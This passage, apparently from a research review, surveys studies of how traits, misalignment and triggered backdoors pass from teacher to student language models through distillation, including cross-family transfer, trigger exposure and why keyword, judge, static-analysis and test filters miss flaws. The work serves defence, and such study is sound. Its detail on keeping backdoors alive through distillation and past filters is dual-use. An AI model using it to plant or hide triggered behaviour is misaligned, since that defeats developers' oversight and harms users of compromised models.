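Here $\theta$ is a weight in the LoRA addition, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinkage. Without shrinkage, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences never named cats, and its weight changes were spread over the equivalent of about 37 directions. When shrinkage was added, the student named cats 78% of the time and its changes were concentrated in the equivalent of between one and two directions. This fits the idea that the student learns something close to a single vector. The fully fine-tuned owl student fits it less well, since it acquired its preference even though its changes were spread over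 nearly 2,000 directions.

These percentages are close to a worst case. For each configuration, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, provided the student still wrote coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts held-out data. When the researchers chose rates that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to the student at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank.

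Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, provide some independent evidence that the amount of data matters. They trained a student model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which processes both images and text, on number sequences from teachers that had a preference for a particular animal or colour. They then measured how far the student's representations of unrelated pictures had moved toward pictures of the favourite, as a percentage of the full distance. The average shift grew from 0.81% with 10,000 sequences to 5.44% with 100,000.

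Transfer also succeeded under full fine-tuning when the sets of numbers were larger, which weakens the earlier suggestion that a fully fine-tuned code model is at less risk. That suggestion rested on experiments with about 10,000 examples, and public code datasets such as OpenCodeInstruct are many times larger. Transfer may also take less data with ordinary text than with numbers. Feng and colleagues repeated the letter-counting experiment with about 11,000 of a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and fully fine-tuned students gained roughly half as much accuracy over the controls as LoRA students did.

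### The system prompt

The other two columns of the wolf table hardly change with rank. At rank 32, the student that named wolves 50.4% of the time under the default prompt did so only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The 12.9% probably overstates what remained of the trait, because a student trained under the ChatGPT prompt reached 13.0% at the same rank with the empty prompt. The model seems to name wolves roughly that often when it has no system prompt.

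Changing the words of the prompt has unpredictable effects. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested students under a prompt that introduced the model as Claude, the highest rate for wolves at any rank rose to 75.8%, while the highest rate for cats fell to 2.6%, from 39.0% under the Qwen prompt. The effect persisted when they moved the Qwen prompt into the user's message at test time, and it grew stronger for owls, so the student seems to respond to the familiar words wherever they appear.

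Some students acquired a preference even when trained without a system prompt. They had learned to associate it with the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of each message in every conversation. When the experimenters removed those tokens as well, the effect disappeared.

A developer who trains a coding model under one fixed prompt and tests it under another could miss a trait that users will encounter. Feng and colleagues trained and tested their student models under the same default prompt, so it is unclear whether a larger dataset would make the trait less dependent on the prompt.

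### Plain gradient descent

Blank and colleagues found another condition that appeared to switch subliminal learning off. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient $g_i$, while an adaptive optimiser such as Adam first divides by the gradient's typical size. Leaving out Adam's momentum term, the two rules are

$$\text{SGD:}\quad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{Adam:}\quad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

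where $v_i$ is a running average of $g_i^2$. If one weight's gradient is usually 100 times larger than another's, SGD moves it 100 times as far and Adam moves the two by similar amounts.

Students trained with SGD did not acquire the preference for cats, even when Blank and colleagues adjusted the learning rate so that SGD and Adam reached a similar training loss. They traced the failure to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which outweighed a weak but consistent push toward the teacher's vector. When they froze those weights and gave all the others the same step size, students acquired the preference without Adam.

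Nief and colleagues, however, reported that SGD worked about as well as Adam in their experiments. Blank and colleagues tried their settings but could not reproduce the result. Morgulis and Hewitt also got SGD to work after an extensive search for settings, though with steered teachers.

The amount of data explains some of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues held the number of training steps equal and found that SGD passed on the preference from 100,000 different sequences but not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. SGD also needed a learning rate 15,000 times larger than Adam's. The amount of data explains why Blank and colleagues saw no transfer with 10,000 sequences, but nobody has explained why Nief and colleagues succeeded with the same number. The dispute matters more for understanding the mechanism than for safety, because developers of language models rarely train with plain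 SGD.

### How the teacher got its trait

Some apparent limits of the student depend on the teacher. Morgulis and Hewitt found that preferences from prompted teachers passed to the student in only one of four models. When they instead installed the preference with a trained steering vector, it passed in all four, including a Llama and a Phi model that had seemed immune. Full fine-tuning also worked with these teachers, on only 10,000 sequences. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen and found that rank made almost no difference, while full fine-tuning passed on less of the preference for owls and cats and about as much for dogs.

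A compromised coding model would more likely get its trait from fine-tuning than from a prompt or a steering vector. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, but Askin and colleagues, who used fine-tuned teachers, found that misalignment passed readily in the same model. A null result with a prompted teacher is therefore weak evidence that a base model is safe.

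### Preferences that cross families in ordinary text

Traits transfer very differently through ordinary text than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues found that a Gemma 3 teacher's filtered answers to everyday instructions could pass on a liking for Ronald Reagan to students from other model families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose him in 74% of test answers and Qwen3-14B in 96%, while control students never did. A liking for Catholicism also passed to both, at 40% for Llama and 12% for Qwen.

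*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a 2025 blog post by draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, was the first to report this effect. They suggested that for broad subjects such as Catholicism, subtle correlations between words are consistent across models. A commenter on the post objected to the name, preferring to call the effect "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for transfer that doesn't occur between different models.

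The choice of name depends on whether the link between the data and the trait is a fact about the world that any model could have learned, like the connection between "reverence" and religion, or an accident of one set of weights, as the link between cats and 432 might be. The evidence favours the first explanation for most of this transfer. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that training on text from a Stalin-admiring teacher could make the student fond of Lenin, which makes sense if the text carried some information about its subject. Transfer also often survived when a third model reworded every answer, which should have removed most of the teacher's peculiar word choices.

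Feng and colleagues looked for leftover meaning in the published data by listing words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "discernment". About one in 200 examples contained a listed word. A newer judge model, given the original instructions, rejected about half of the sampled examples with a listed word and 2% of the rest. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with the newer judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often, though the comparison used only one seed. The remaining effect could come from hints that this judge also missed, or from weak transfer between model families like the transfer they saw with numbers.

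Paraphrasing gives a teacher less freedom than writing its own answers. When misaligned teachers only reworded existing answers, misalignment hardly passed between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A Llama student became somewhat more misaligned after training on Qwen's paraphrases, but a Qwen student trained on Llama's paraphrases did not.

Training a student from an unrelated family therefore helps diagnose how a trait is passed on. If that student acquires the trait too, the data probably contains hints that a sufficiently careful reader could find. In code, such hints can appear in comments, names and the choice of libraries. A teacher that favoured one company's products might import that company's packages slightly more often, and a student from any family could learn the same habit.

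### What the teacher's origin means for a developer

Training on code from a model in a different family gives a developer good protection against purely subliminal transfer. For example, a trait hidden in the statistical patterns of GLM's output would probably have had little effect on Shen and colleagues' Qwen student. Using a different family does not protect against anything written in the code itself. The cheating that Khalifa and colleagues studied passed from OpenAI's o4-mini to Qwen students, and a student from any family can learn to write an unsafe database query. It can also learn a backdoor if the data contains both the trigger and the response.

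Within one model family, the history of the weights matters more than the name. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next used a 480-billion-parameter teacher for an 80-billion-parameter student, and the results for Qwen2.5 suggest that little would pass subliminally between models of such different sizes. This would not hold for a small model made by cutting down a larger one, since the two would share weights. Two models of the same size may also share a base even if one is sold for chat and the other for code. Unless the developer can establish that they came from separate pretraining runs, it is safer to assume that they share a base.

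An earlier version of the same model is the riskiest teacher if the new version continues from its weights. Animal preferences, cheating at chess and misalignment have all passed through filtered data in a similar setup. Further training between versions may weaken the link, but results from the OLMo siblings suggest that ordinary fine-tuning does not remove it. If the developer pretrained the new version from scratch, the old one is more like a teacher of a different size, and subliminal transfer should be weak.

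Public datasets make these distinctions harder to apply, because the person who generates the data does not know who will train on it. Examples from a compromised Qwen model might barely affect a Llama student but strongly affect a student built from the same Qwen weights. A developer can judge the risk only if the dataset's documentation identifies the exact model that generated each part.

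## When a triggered backdoor survives distillation

A backdoor gives a student much less to learn from than general misalignment does, because the teacher behaves normally without the trigger. Whether the student learns the backdoor depends mainly on trigger exposure (the share of prompts that contain the trigger) and on whether the student trains only on the teacher's text or also on its output probabilities.

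### Rare triggers and clean prompts

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could design a backdoor to pass from a language model to a smaller student trained only on clean data. According to De Muri and colleagues, that work concerned text classification, where a model only picks a label, and assumed the attacker knew the student's training data. De Muri and colleagues wanted to know what happens to backdoors that were not designed to survive distillation when the student writes free text.

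The experiment used the six backdoored versions of Llama 2 described earlier, all of which comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Each served as the teacher for a clean Llama 2 student, trained by logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
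|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Every student complied with less than 6% of triggered requests. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students' low rates are weak evidence that distillation blocks a backdoor. The last row is better evidence, because the teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student stayed close to the untouched model's 1%. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to the rarity of the trigger words, which appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions at most.

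### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues then tested a trigger made of several words that are each common in the distillation prompts but seldom appear together, and this time the backdoor often passed to the student. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The target behaviour was complying with harmful requests in one version and answering in French in the other.

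The backdoor survived because a teacher also responds weakly to parts of its trigger. When a prompt contains only one of the trigger words, the teacher still writes a normal answer, but it gives slightly more probability to tokens that belong to the target behaviour. For example, the chance of opening with a French word might rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Sampled text would almost never show this change, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to it in every prompt containing the word. The student therefore learns to make French slightly more likely for each trigger word, and these effects presumably add up when all the words appear together.

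To check this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca prompt that contained any of the trigger words, then put the prompts back in stages. Transfer grew as the prompts returned, and most of the growth came from prompts with exactly one of the words, which are by far the most numerous. So the student was exposed mostly to fragments of the trigger, though all three words did occur together in 128 Alpaca examples. When French was the target, a few of those examples may have had visibly French answers.

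The experiment included a code dataset, CodeAlpaca. The table shows students trained on it, depending on where the trigger's words were common.

| Where the words were common | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca only | 8.9% | 2.3% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Alpaca, chat logs and CodeAlpaca | 36.9% | 9.0% | 64.0% | 3.1% |

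Students that learned from a clean teacher on CodeAlpaca complied with 9.0% of harmful requests and never answered in French, so the 8.9% in the first row is no worse than the result of ordinary distillation. The trigger still had some effect in that student, which complied with only 2.3% of requests without the trigger, probably because the backdoored teacher's training included many refusals. The French results show more clearly that a student can acquire a backdoor while training only on programming tasks, even if the attacker planned for a different dataset.

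Unlike the transfer of animal preferences in the previous section, this kind of transfer hardly depends on how the student's weights are updated. On Alpaca, the triggered rate of harmful answers was 23.9% with full fine-tuning and 22.4% with LoRA. The learning rate mattered more. Increasing it tenfold raised the LoRA student's rate from 22.9% to 48.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. A developer could double the strength of an inherited backdoor with a routine change of settings and see almost no change in the benchmark results.

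### From Llama 2 to Mistral

Sharing a base model was almost essential for subliminal learning through numbers, but it isn't for backdoors triggered by common words. De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with three other pairs of models, including a Llama 2 teacher and a student from a different company, Mistral.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with trigger | Harmful answers, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
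|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred to Mistral at least as well as it did within the Llama 2 family. That makes sense if the student learns a link between certain English words and French output, since any multilingual model already represents both and can connect them without sharing the teacher's weights. However, logit distillation requires the two models to have compatible vocabularies, which rules out many pairs.

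The Mistral student complied with 21.1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 20.7% with it, so it had a general weakness rather than a backdoor. The Qwen student did respond to the trigger, but it also complied with nearly half of the harmful requests without it. Perhaps these students learned the teacher's greater tendency to comply without learning to limit it to triggered requests. Or distillation may have weakened their safety training, as it did in Llama students of a clean teacher, which complied with about 20% of harmful requests after training on mathematics. The figures are consistent with both explanations. A student like this is more dangerous in everyday use than a properly backdoored one, but a developer is much more likely to notice the problem.

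### Text or probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed only what the student received from the teacher. Their teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, answered triggered prompts with a fixed refusal sentence 98.5–100% of the time. The students were the same size or smaller and trained on 3,000 examples with no planted trigger, either open questions from the public dataset Dolly or lists of numbers. They learned from either the teacher's sampled text or its probabilities. The table shows how often students refused triggered prompts after training on Dolly, with a trigger made of common words.

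| Student | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Averaged across all four triggers and both kinds of data, students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% refused by untouched models. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5%. The student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts refused only about 4% of the same prompts without the trigger, so it had learned to respond to the trigger as well as to refuse.

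Three of the four triggers were rare: a made-up word and two arbitrary numbers. These also partly transferred through the probabilities, with refusal rates of 6.5–46% on Dolly, which conflicts with the finding by De Muri and colleagues that rare triggers fail. The distillation method doesn't explain the conflict, because the earlier test also used logit distillation, although Mansurov and colleagues describe it as sequence distillation. Differences in the teachers and the target behavior are more likely explanations. Nearly all of the earlier teachers had weak backdoors, whereas the backdoors in these teachers were close to perfect. The target behavior here was also refusal, which every chat model can already do, while the earlier target was complying with harmful requests, which goes against safety training.

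Only a judge model detected the students' refusals, because none of the students reproduced the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. A search for that sentence gave a rate of 0% even for the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

### Benchmark knowledge as a comparison

Mansurov and colleagues ran the same procedure with an untriggered trait, knowledge of a benchmark. They fine-tuned one set of teachers on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, including the questions later used for evaluation. They trained another set on practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Most students trained on these teachers' number sequences or Dolly answers improved on the benchmark. On GPQA, the average score rose from 26.3% to 29.4% with the text of number sequences and to 31.1% with the text of Dolly answers. Training on probabilities instead of text gave 28.2% and 31.1%, respectively.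 Unlike the backdoor, benchmark knowledge passed to students through text as well as it did through probabilities.

The GPQA gains are small, however. The evaluation set has 198 questions, so a three-point gain is about six questions, or roughly one standard error for a single model. Most of the results also come from a single training run. The number-sequence result looks even weaker in light of a control experiment with Qwen3-0.6B. Numbers from a teacher that had never seen GPQA raised the score from 26.3% to 28.3%, while numbers from the GPQA-trained teacher raised it to 29.8%, which is three more correct answers than the control.

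ARC-Challenge gives firmer evidence because it has more than a thousand test questions. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.0% before training, 47.4% after training on a clean teacher's numbers, and 56.3% when trained instead on the ARC teacher's numbers. The Gemma models barely changed, but the Gemma teacher had scored slightly lower than its untouched version, so there was little improvement to pass on. Some of Qwen's gain may come from getting better at multiple-choice questions rather than from knowing more science.

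Even so, it is surprising that a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned anything from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, because a preference for cats did not pass between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Mansurov and colleagues mention that Qwen3's developers used distillation to improve their smaller models, which might have left the two models more similar internally than separate pretraining would. The result could also be due to chance, since each condition was run only once.

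The contrast between the two traits still fits the idea that sampled text carries broad changes in a teacher much better than conditional ones.

### A conditional rule carried by numbers

With enough data, even sampled text without the trigger can carry a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers followed the rule on 95.5% of prompts with female names and never answered other prompts in French. The students had the same base model and were trained only on number sequences.

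The main experiment used logit distillation on about 90,000 sequences. The researchers kept the half of the teacher's answers that best distinguished it from the untouched model, which would tend to strengthen the effect. They also restricted the probabilities to tokens that occur in number lists, so the student never saw the teacher's probability for a French word. Three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, with individual rates from 15.0% to 38.8%, and on 0.0% of other prompts. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teachers had not trained on, so the students had learned something close to the general rule.

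Another student trained on sampled numbers alone. It showed no sign of the backdoor until it had seen about 3.4 million of its 4.5 million training sequences. Its rate of French when the name was present then peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training, and it again produced no French when the name was absent. This teacher got its backdoor from a steering vector instead of fine-tuning, so the difference between the two experiments can't be attributed to the probabilities alone.

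Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, and their null result for text may not hold with a thousand times as many. Public code datasets such as OpenCodeInstruct are that large, but nobody knows whether code would carry a conditional rule as numbers did. A student built on a different base model from the teacher's would probably be safe from this route.

### An owl preference that lost its trigger

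A backdoor can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In an informal test reported on an online forum, two experimenters fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the teacher, to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with the word "mango". The teacher then answered ordinary instructions without that word, and the experimenters removed any answer that mentioned mangos, owls or related words such as "nocturnal". They trained students with the same base model on the remaining answers.

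When asked for their favourite animal, the students named owls more often than control students did. The trigger word "mango" did not raise the rate, and if anything lowered it, so the students had picked up a weak preference for owls but not its dependence on the trigger.

The result may be due more to this teacher showing its preference without the trigger than to how backdoors behave in general. Some of the discarded answers mentioned owls openly without the trigger, and the filter removed 3–5% of the backdoored teacher's answers, compared with 1–2% of a control teacher's. Such a teacher has an ordinary preference for owls as well as a backdoor, and the ordinary preference could have passed to the student subliminally or through hints that the filter missed. The owl rate also varied widely when the experimenters replaced "mango" with other words, which makes it hard to tell a real effect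 from noise. In the French experiment, where the teachers never showed the trait without the trigger, the trigger condition survived.

### When a few prompts contain the trigger

Everything changes if an attacker slips triggered prompts into a public collection, because the student can then simply imitate the teacher's triggered answers.

*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods at a trigger exposure of 2%, or about 190 of the 9,600 prompts in each run. Teacher and student were both Llama-3.2-3B. The trigger was an uncommon word somewhere in the prompt, and the target behavior was compliance with harmful requests.

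| Training method | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| Logit distillation | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| On-policy loss, applied to the teacher's text | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |

Sequence distillation, which passed on nothing in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, gives the student a working backdoor here. On-policy distillation transfers the backdoor considerably more effectively. Most of that advantage disappears in the third row, where the loss is the same but fixed text from the teacher replaces the student's own writing. The student seems to learn a backdoor best when the teacher corrects the kind of text the student produces. For misalignment without a trigger, however, on-policy distillation did no better than logit distillation.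 The false trigger rate for the on-policy students varied a great deal between runs, so 15.8% is only a rough figure.

The effect appeared in four pairs of models, including a Qwen3-32B teacher with an 8-billion-parameter student. At 0.5% exposure, or about 50 prompts, the on-policy students reached 31.7–71.7%. At 2% exposure, other targets also passed to all four students, which mislabelled the sentiment of a sentence in over 90% of triggered cases and spoke like a pirate in 69–77%.

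### Why removing harmful answers does not help

Askin and colleagues had found that filtering out an on-policy student's harmful answers does not stop untriggered misalignment from passing to the student. Fu and colleagues found the same for backdoors. When they deleted harmful answers before the teacher scored them, attack success still rose with exposure, much as it did without the filter.

The loss explains why. Take a single position in an answer and let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for token $v$. Let $q_T(v)$ be the teacher's probability when the prompt contains the trigger, and $q_C(v)$ its probability when a harmless synonym stands in the trigger's place. The trigger changes the teacher's support for the token by

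$$\delta(v) = \log\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)}.$$

The on-policy loss at this position is $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. Subtracting the loss with $q_C$ from the loss with $q_T$ cancels the student's own terms and leaves

$$\Delta\ell = -\sum_v p(v)\,\delta(v).$$

If $z_v$ is the score from which the student computes its probability for $v$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial z_v} = -\,p(v)\Big[\delta(v) - \sum_u p(u)\,\delta(u)\Big].$$

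Training moves each score against this gradient. Compared with the clean prompt, the triggered prompt therefore raises the score of every token whose support increases by more than the average.

Suppose the first token begins either a refusal or a harmful answer. The teacher gives these two options probabilities of 95% and 5% on the clean prompt, and 5% and 95% on the triggered prompt. The trigger therefore changes the teacher's log-probability by about −2.94 for refusing and +2.94 for complying. For a student that refuses 90% of the time, the average change, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is −2.36, so the push toward complying is $0.1 \times (2.94 + 2.36) \approx 0.53$. The sum covers both tokens, whichever one the student wrote. A student can therefore write a flawless refusal that passes any filter and still move toward complying, because of how the teacher scored the first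 token.

The factor $p(v)$ slows this down at the start. If the student complies only once in 1,000 times, the same calculation gives a push of about 0.006. The push gets stronger as the student complies more often, which may be part of why scoring the student's current text works so well.

Fu and colleagues confirmed that these differences cause the transfer. For each pair of prompts, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities with and without the trigger, and used the average to train the student on both prompts. This removed the difference but kept what the two had in common. The gap between the student's triggered and untriggered behaviour fell almost to zero. In another version, they kept the differences at full size but swapped the two sets of log-probabilities in half of the pairs, so the trigger no longer shifted them in a consistent direction. The gap also shrank, and in some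 models it reversed.

### Whether the student has the same backdoor

A high attack success rate shows that the trigger works, but not that the student is responding to that trigger in particular. It might refuse whenever a prompt contains something strange. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, separated these possibilities with a measure they call selectivity. Their trigger was a rare two-letter string and the target was a fixed refusal. Let $A$ be the refusal rate with the trigger and $C_1,\dots,C_6$ the rates with six other meaningless strings of the same length. Then

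$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

Selectivity, $S$, is the rate at which a model reacts to the trigger minus the rate at which it reacts to another odd string. A model that always reacts to the trigger and never to other strings scores 1, and one that reacts equally to both scores 0. In one experiment, Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% with another string, so $S = 0.96 - 0.51 = 0.45$. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so $S = 0.16 - 0.19 = -0.03$. These students still refused more often than an ordinary model would, but they had no backdoor tied to the trigger.

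That was one of six settings. The researchers used teachers of 3 or 4 billion parameters from three families, with students of 0.5 or 1 billion. The trigger appeared in 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts (5%), either at a random point or always at the end. The students learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities. Each cell of the table gives the refusal rate with the trigger, then the average refusal rate with the other strings.

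| Family and position of trigger | Teacher | Student | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Qwen, end | 100% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.86 | 0.54 |
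| Gemma, end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.87 | 0.81 |

When the trigger's position varied, every student was less selective than its teacher. The backdoor barely reached the Qwen student. It survived in the Gemma student, but more of the wrong strings set it off than in the teacher. When the trigger came at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were much more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teacher refused almost anything that ended in two stray letters, while its student refused a narrower set of endings, closer to the real trigger.

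### Students trained without a teacher

A student can't learn a precise backdoor from a teacher that doesn't have one, so the precision must have come from the data. Sumit and colleagues checked this by training students on the same prompts without a teacher. They replaced the teacher's answers to the 2,850 clean prompts with answers written by people, and paired the 150 triggered prompts with the fixed refusal.

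With the trigger at the end, the Llama student reached a selectivity of 0.89 without a teacher and 0.91 with one, and the Gemma student reached 0.77 and 0.81. In both families, 150 examples were enough to install the backdoor, and the teacher's other answers and probabilities added little. The teacher can still do harm, because somebody has to write those 150 refusals in a normal pipeline, and a clean teacher would have answered the prompts properly.

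The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did depend on its teacher. Its selectivity was 0.01 without a teacher, 0.40 when it trained on the teacher's text, and 0.51 when it also trained on the teacher's probabilities. The triggered examples were identical in the first two cases, so the improvement from 0.01 to 0.40 came entirely from the clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits text from its own model family more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples. Training loss was indeed much lower on the teacher's text. If they are right, harmless answers from a compromised teacher can help a student learn a backdoor even though the answers contain no trace of it.

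When the trigger appeared at random positions, selectivity was lower without a teacher in both model families where the backdoor passed. It dropped from 0.19 to 0.03 in Llama and from 0.54 to 0.10 in Gemma.

The data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of prompts still refused 44–89% of prompts that had it in the middle, depending on the training run. Their students refused only 10–14% of those prompts, but 85–88% of prompts with the trigger at the end. A developer who knew the trigger but tested it only in the middle of prompts would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

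### How many triggered prompts are enough

Sumit and colleagues varied the exposure for the Qwen student with the trigger at the end. Selectivity was 0.01 at 2% exposure, 0.51 at 5%, and about the same at 10%. Fu and colleagues got a strong backdoor at 2%, but they used different models and targets. Their dataset was also larger, so 2% was about 190 prompts, compared with 60 in the Qwen experiment. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier work on data poisoning which found that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

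If the same is true of distillation, the percentage of triggered prompts in a dataset is a misleading measure of risk. Two hundred triggered prompts would make up 0.004% of a dataset with 5 million examples. Nobody has run that experiment with a backdoored teacher, and a larger dataset could dilute the signal, but a small percentage alone doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

When the training data contained no triggered prompts, every student's selectivity was within 0.004 of zero, even though the students trained partly on the teacher's probabilities. But Sumit and colleagues counted only exact copies of the fixed refusal, and Mansurov and colleagues would also have reported zero if they had counted that way. The result is therefore good evidence that students don't copy the refusal word for word, but weaker evidence that they inherit nothing.

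### Vulnerable code as the target

None of these distillation experiments used vulnerable code as the target behavior. Their teachers refused, complied with harmful requests, switched to French, changed their style or gave a wrong label. CodeAlpaca only supplied the prompts. No experiment appears to have tested the case that matters most for a coding model, in which the teacher writes an unsafe database query when it sees a trigger and a safe one otherwise.

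The closest evidence comes from Betley and colleagues, who trained a variant of their insecure-code model to have a triggered backdoor. It learned the backdoor directly from data much like the code a backdoored teacher would write. With enough exposure to such data, a student would probably learn a code backdoor through sequence distillation in the same way, whatever its base model.

Transfer without exposure is much harder to predict. A refusal or a French answer differs from a normal answer from the first word, whereas a vulnerable function may differ from a safe one in only a few tokens near the end. That leaves fewer places where the teacher's probabilities could pass the backdoor to the student. But a student has strong safety training against complying with harmful requests and probably much less against writing unsafe queries, so its coding habits might be easier to change.

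The form of the trigger may matter as well. Sumit and colleagues chose their control strings partly to distinguish associative backdoors, in which a code model links one trigger to one response, from distributional ones, in which it reacts to unusual input in general. Researchers have produced both kinds in a 350-million-parameter code model, without a teacher model, by poisoning 5% of its fine-tuning data. When the triggers were comments in the code, the model wrote the attacker's line in about 91% of triggered cases and 2% of clean ones. When the triggers were changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable, the rates were 31% and 17.5%. Four of five models trained on a single structural trigger also reacted to other structural changes, absent from their training data, in 35–55% of cases.

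A teacher with a distributional backdoor would write malicious code in answer to many ordinary prompts, so the student would see plenty of it even if the trigger never appeared in the data. Anyone who checked a modest sample of the teacher's output could also easily find the malicious code, whereas an associative backdoor would leave almost nothing to find until a prompt contained the right comment.

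## What content filters remove and what they miss

The keyword lists, judge models, static analysers and unit tests described earlier are all content filters, which keep or remove a training example based on its content. Each measures something narrower than whether the data is safe, and they miss many flaws, even ones visible in the example.

### What each check measures

A keyword filter only matches strings. It takes little compute and is predictable, but it can discard harmless text and still miss what it was meant to catch. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tried to remove every sign of deletion from an agent's plans. They discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "remove", "clean" and "flush", which are common words in programming. For one teacher, the filter kept only 64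 of 400 plans. It still missed a call to a function named purge_records because of how the pattern defined word boundaries.

A judge model catches a problem only if its prompt asks about it and the model notices it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same rewritten sentences for accuracy. The second judge rejected 1–2% of the sentences that the first had accepted. It would also have accepted 8–9% of the first judge's rejects on neutral subjects, and 35–52% of those that were insults about animals, for which it had slightly different instructions. A strict judge can therefore discard a lot of sound data. Similar models may also overlook the same things, so agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

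What static analysis finds depends on its rules, and common tools miss a lot. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two common tools with human reviewers on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. Each program was written for a task that tends to produce a particular weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs. The last column and last row of the table are calculated from their figures. The last column shows what share of the remaining programs would be vulnerable if a developer discarded everything the tool flagged.

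| Filter | Vulnerable programs caught | Alarms that were correct | Vulnerable share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 32% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 30% |
| Either tool | about 58% | about 51% | about 30% |

Filtering with Semgrep would remove 40% of the dataset, and nearly a third of the remaining code would still be vulnerable. The reviewers checked only for the weakness each task targeted, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real flaws of another kind.

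Unit tests check only outputs, so a program can pass them all and still be insecure. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with separate tests for function and security. Among programs that worked but were insecure, the static analysers Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6%. A pipeline that ran ordinary unit tests and then both analysers would have kept nearly all of these programs. Many of the benchmark's weaknesses have no pattern for a rule to match. For example, a missing permission check leaves no suspicious line in the code.

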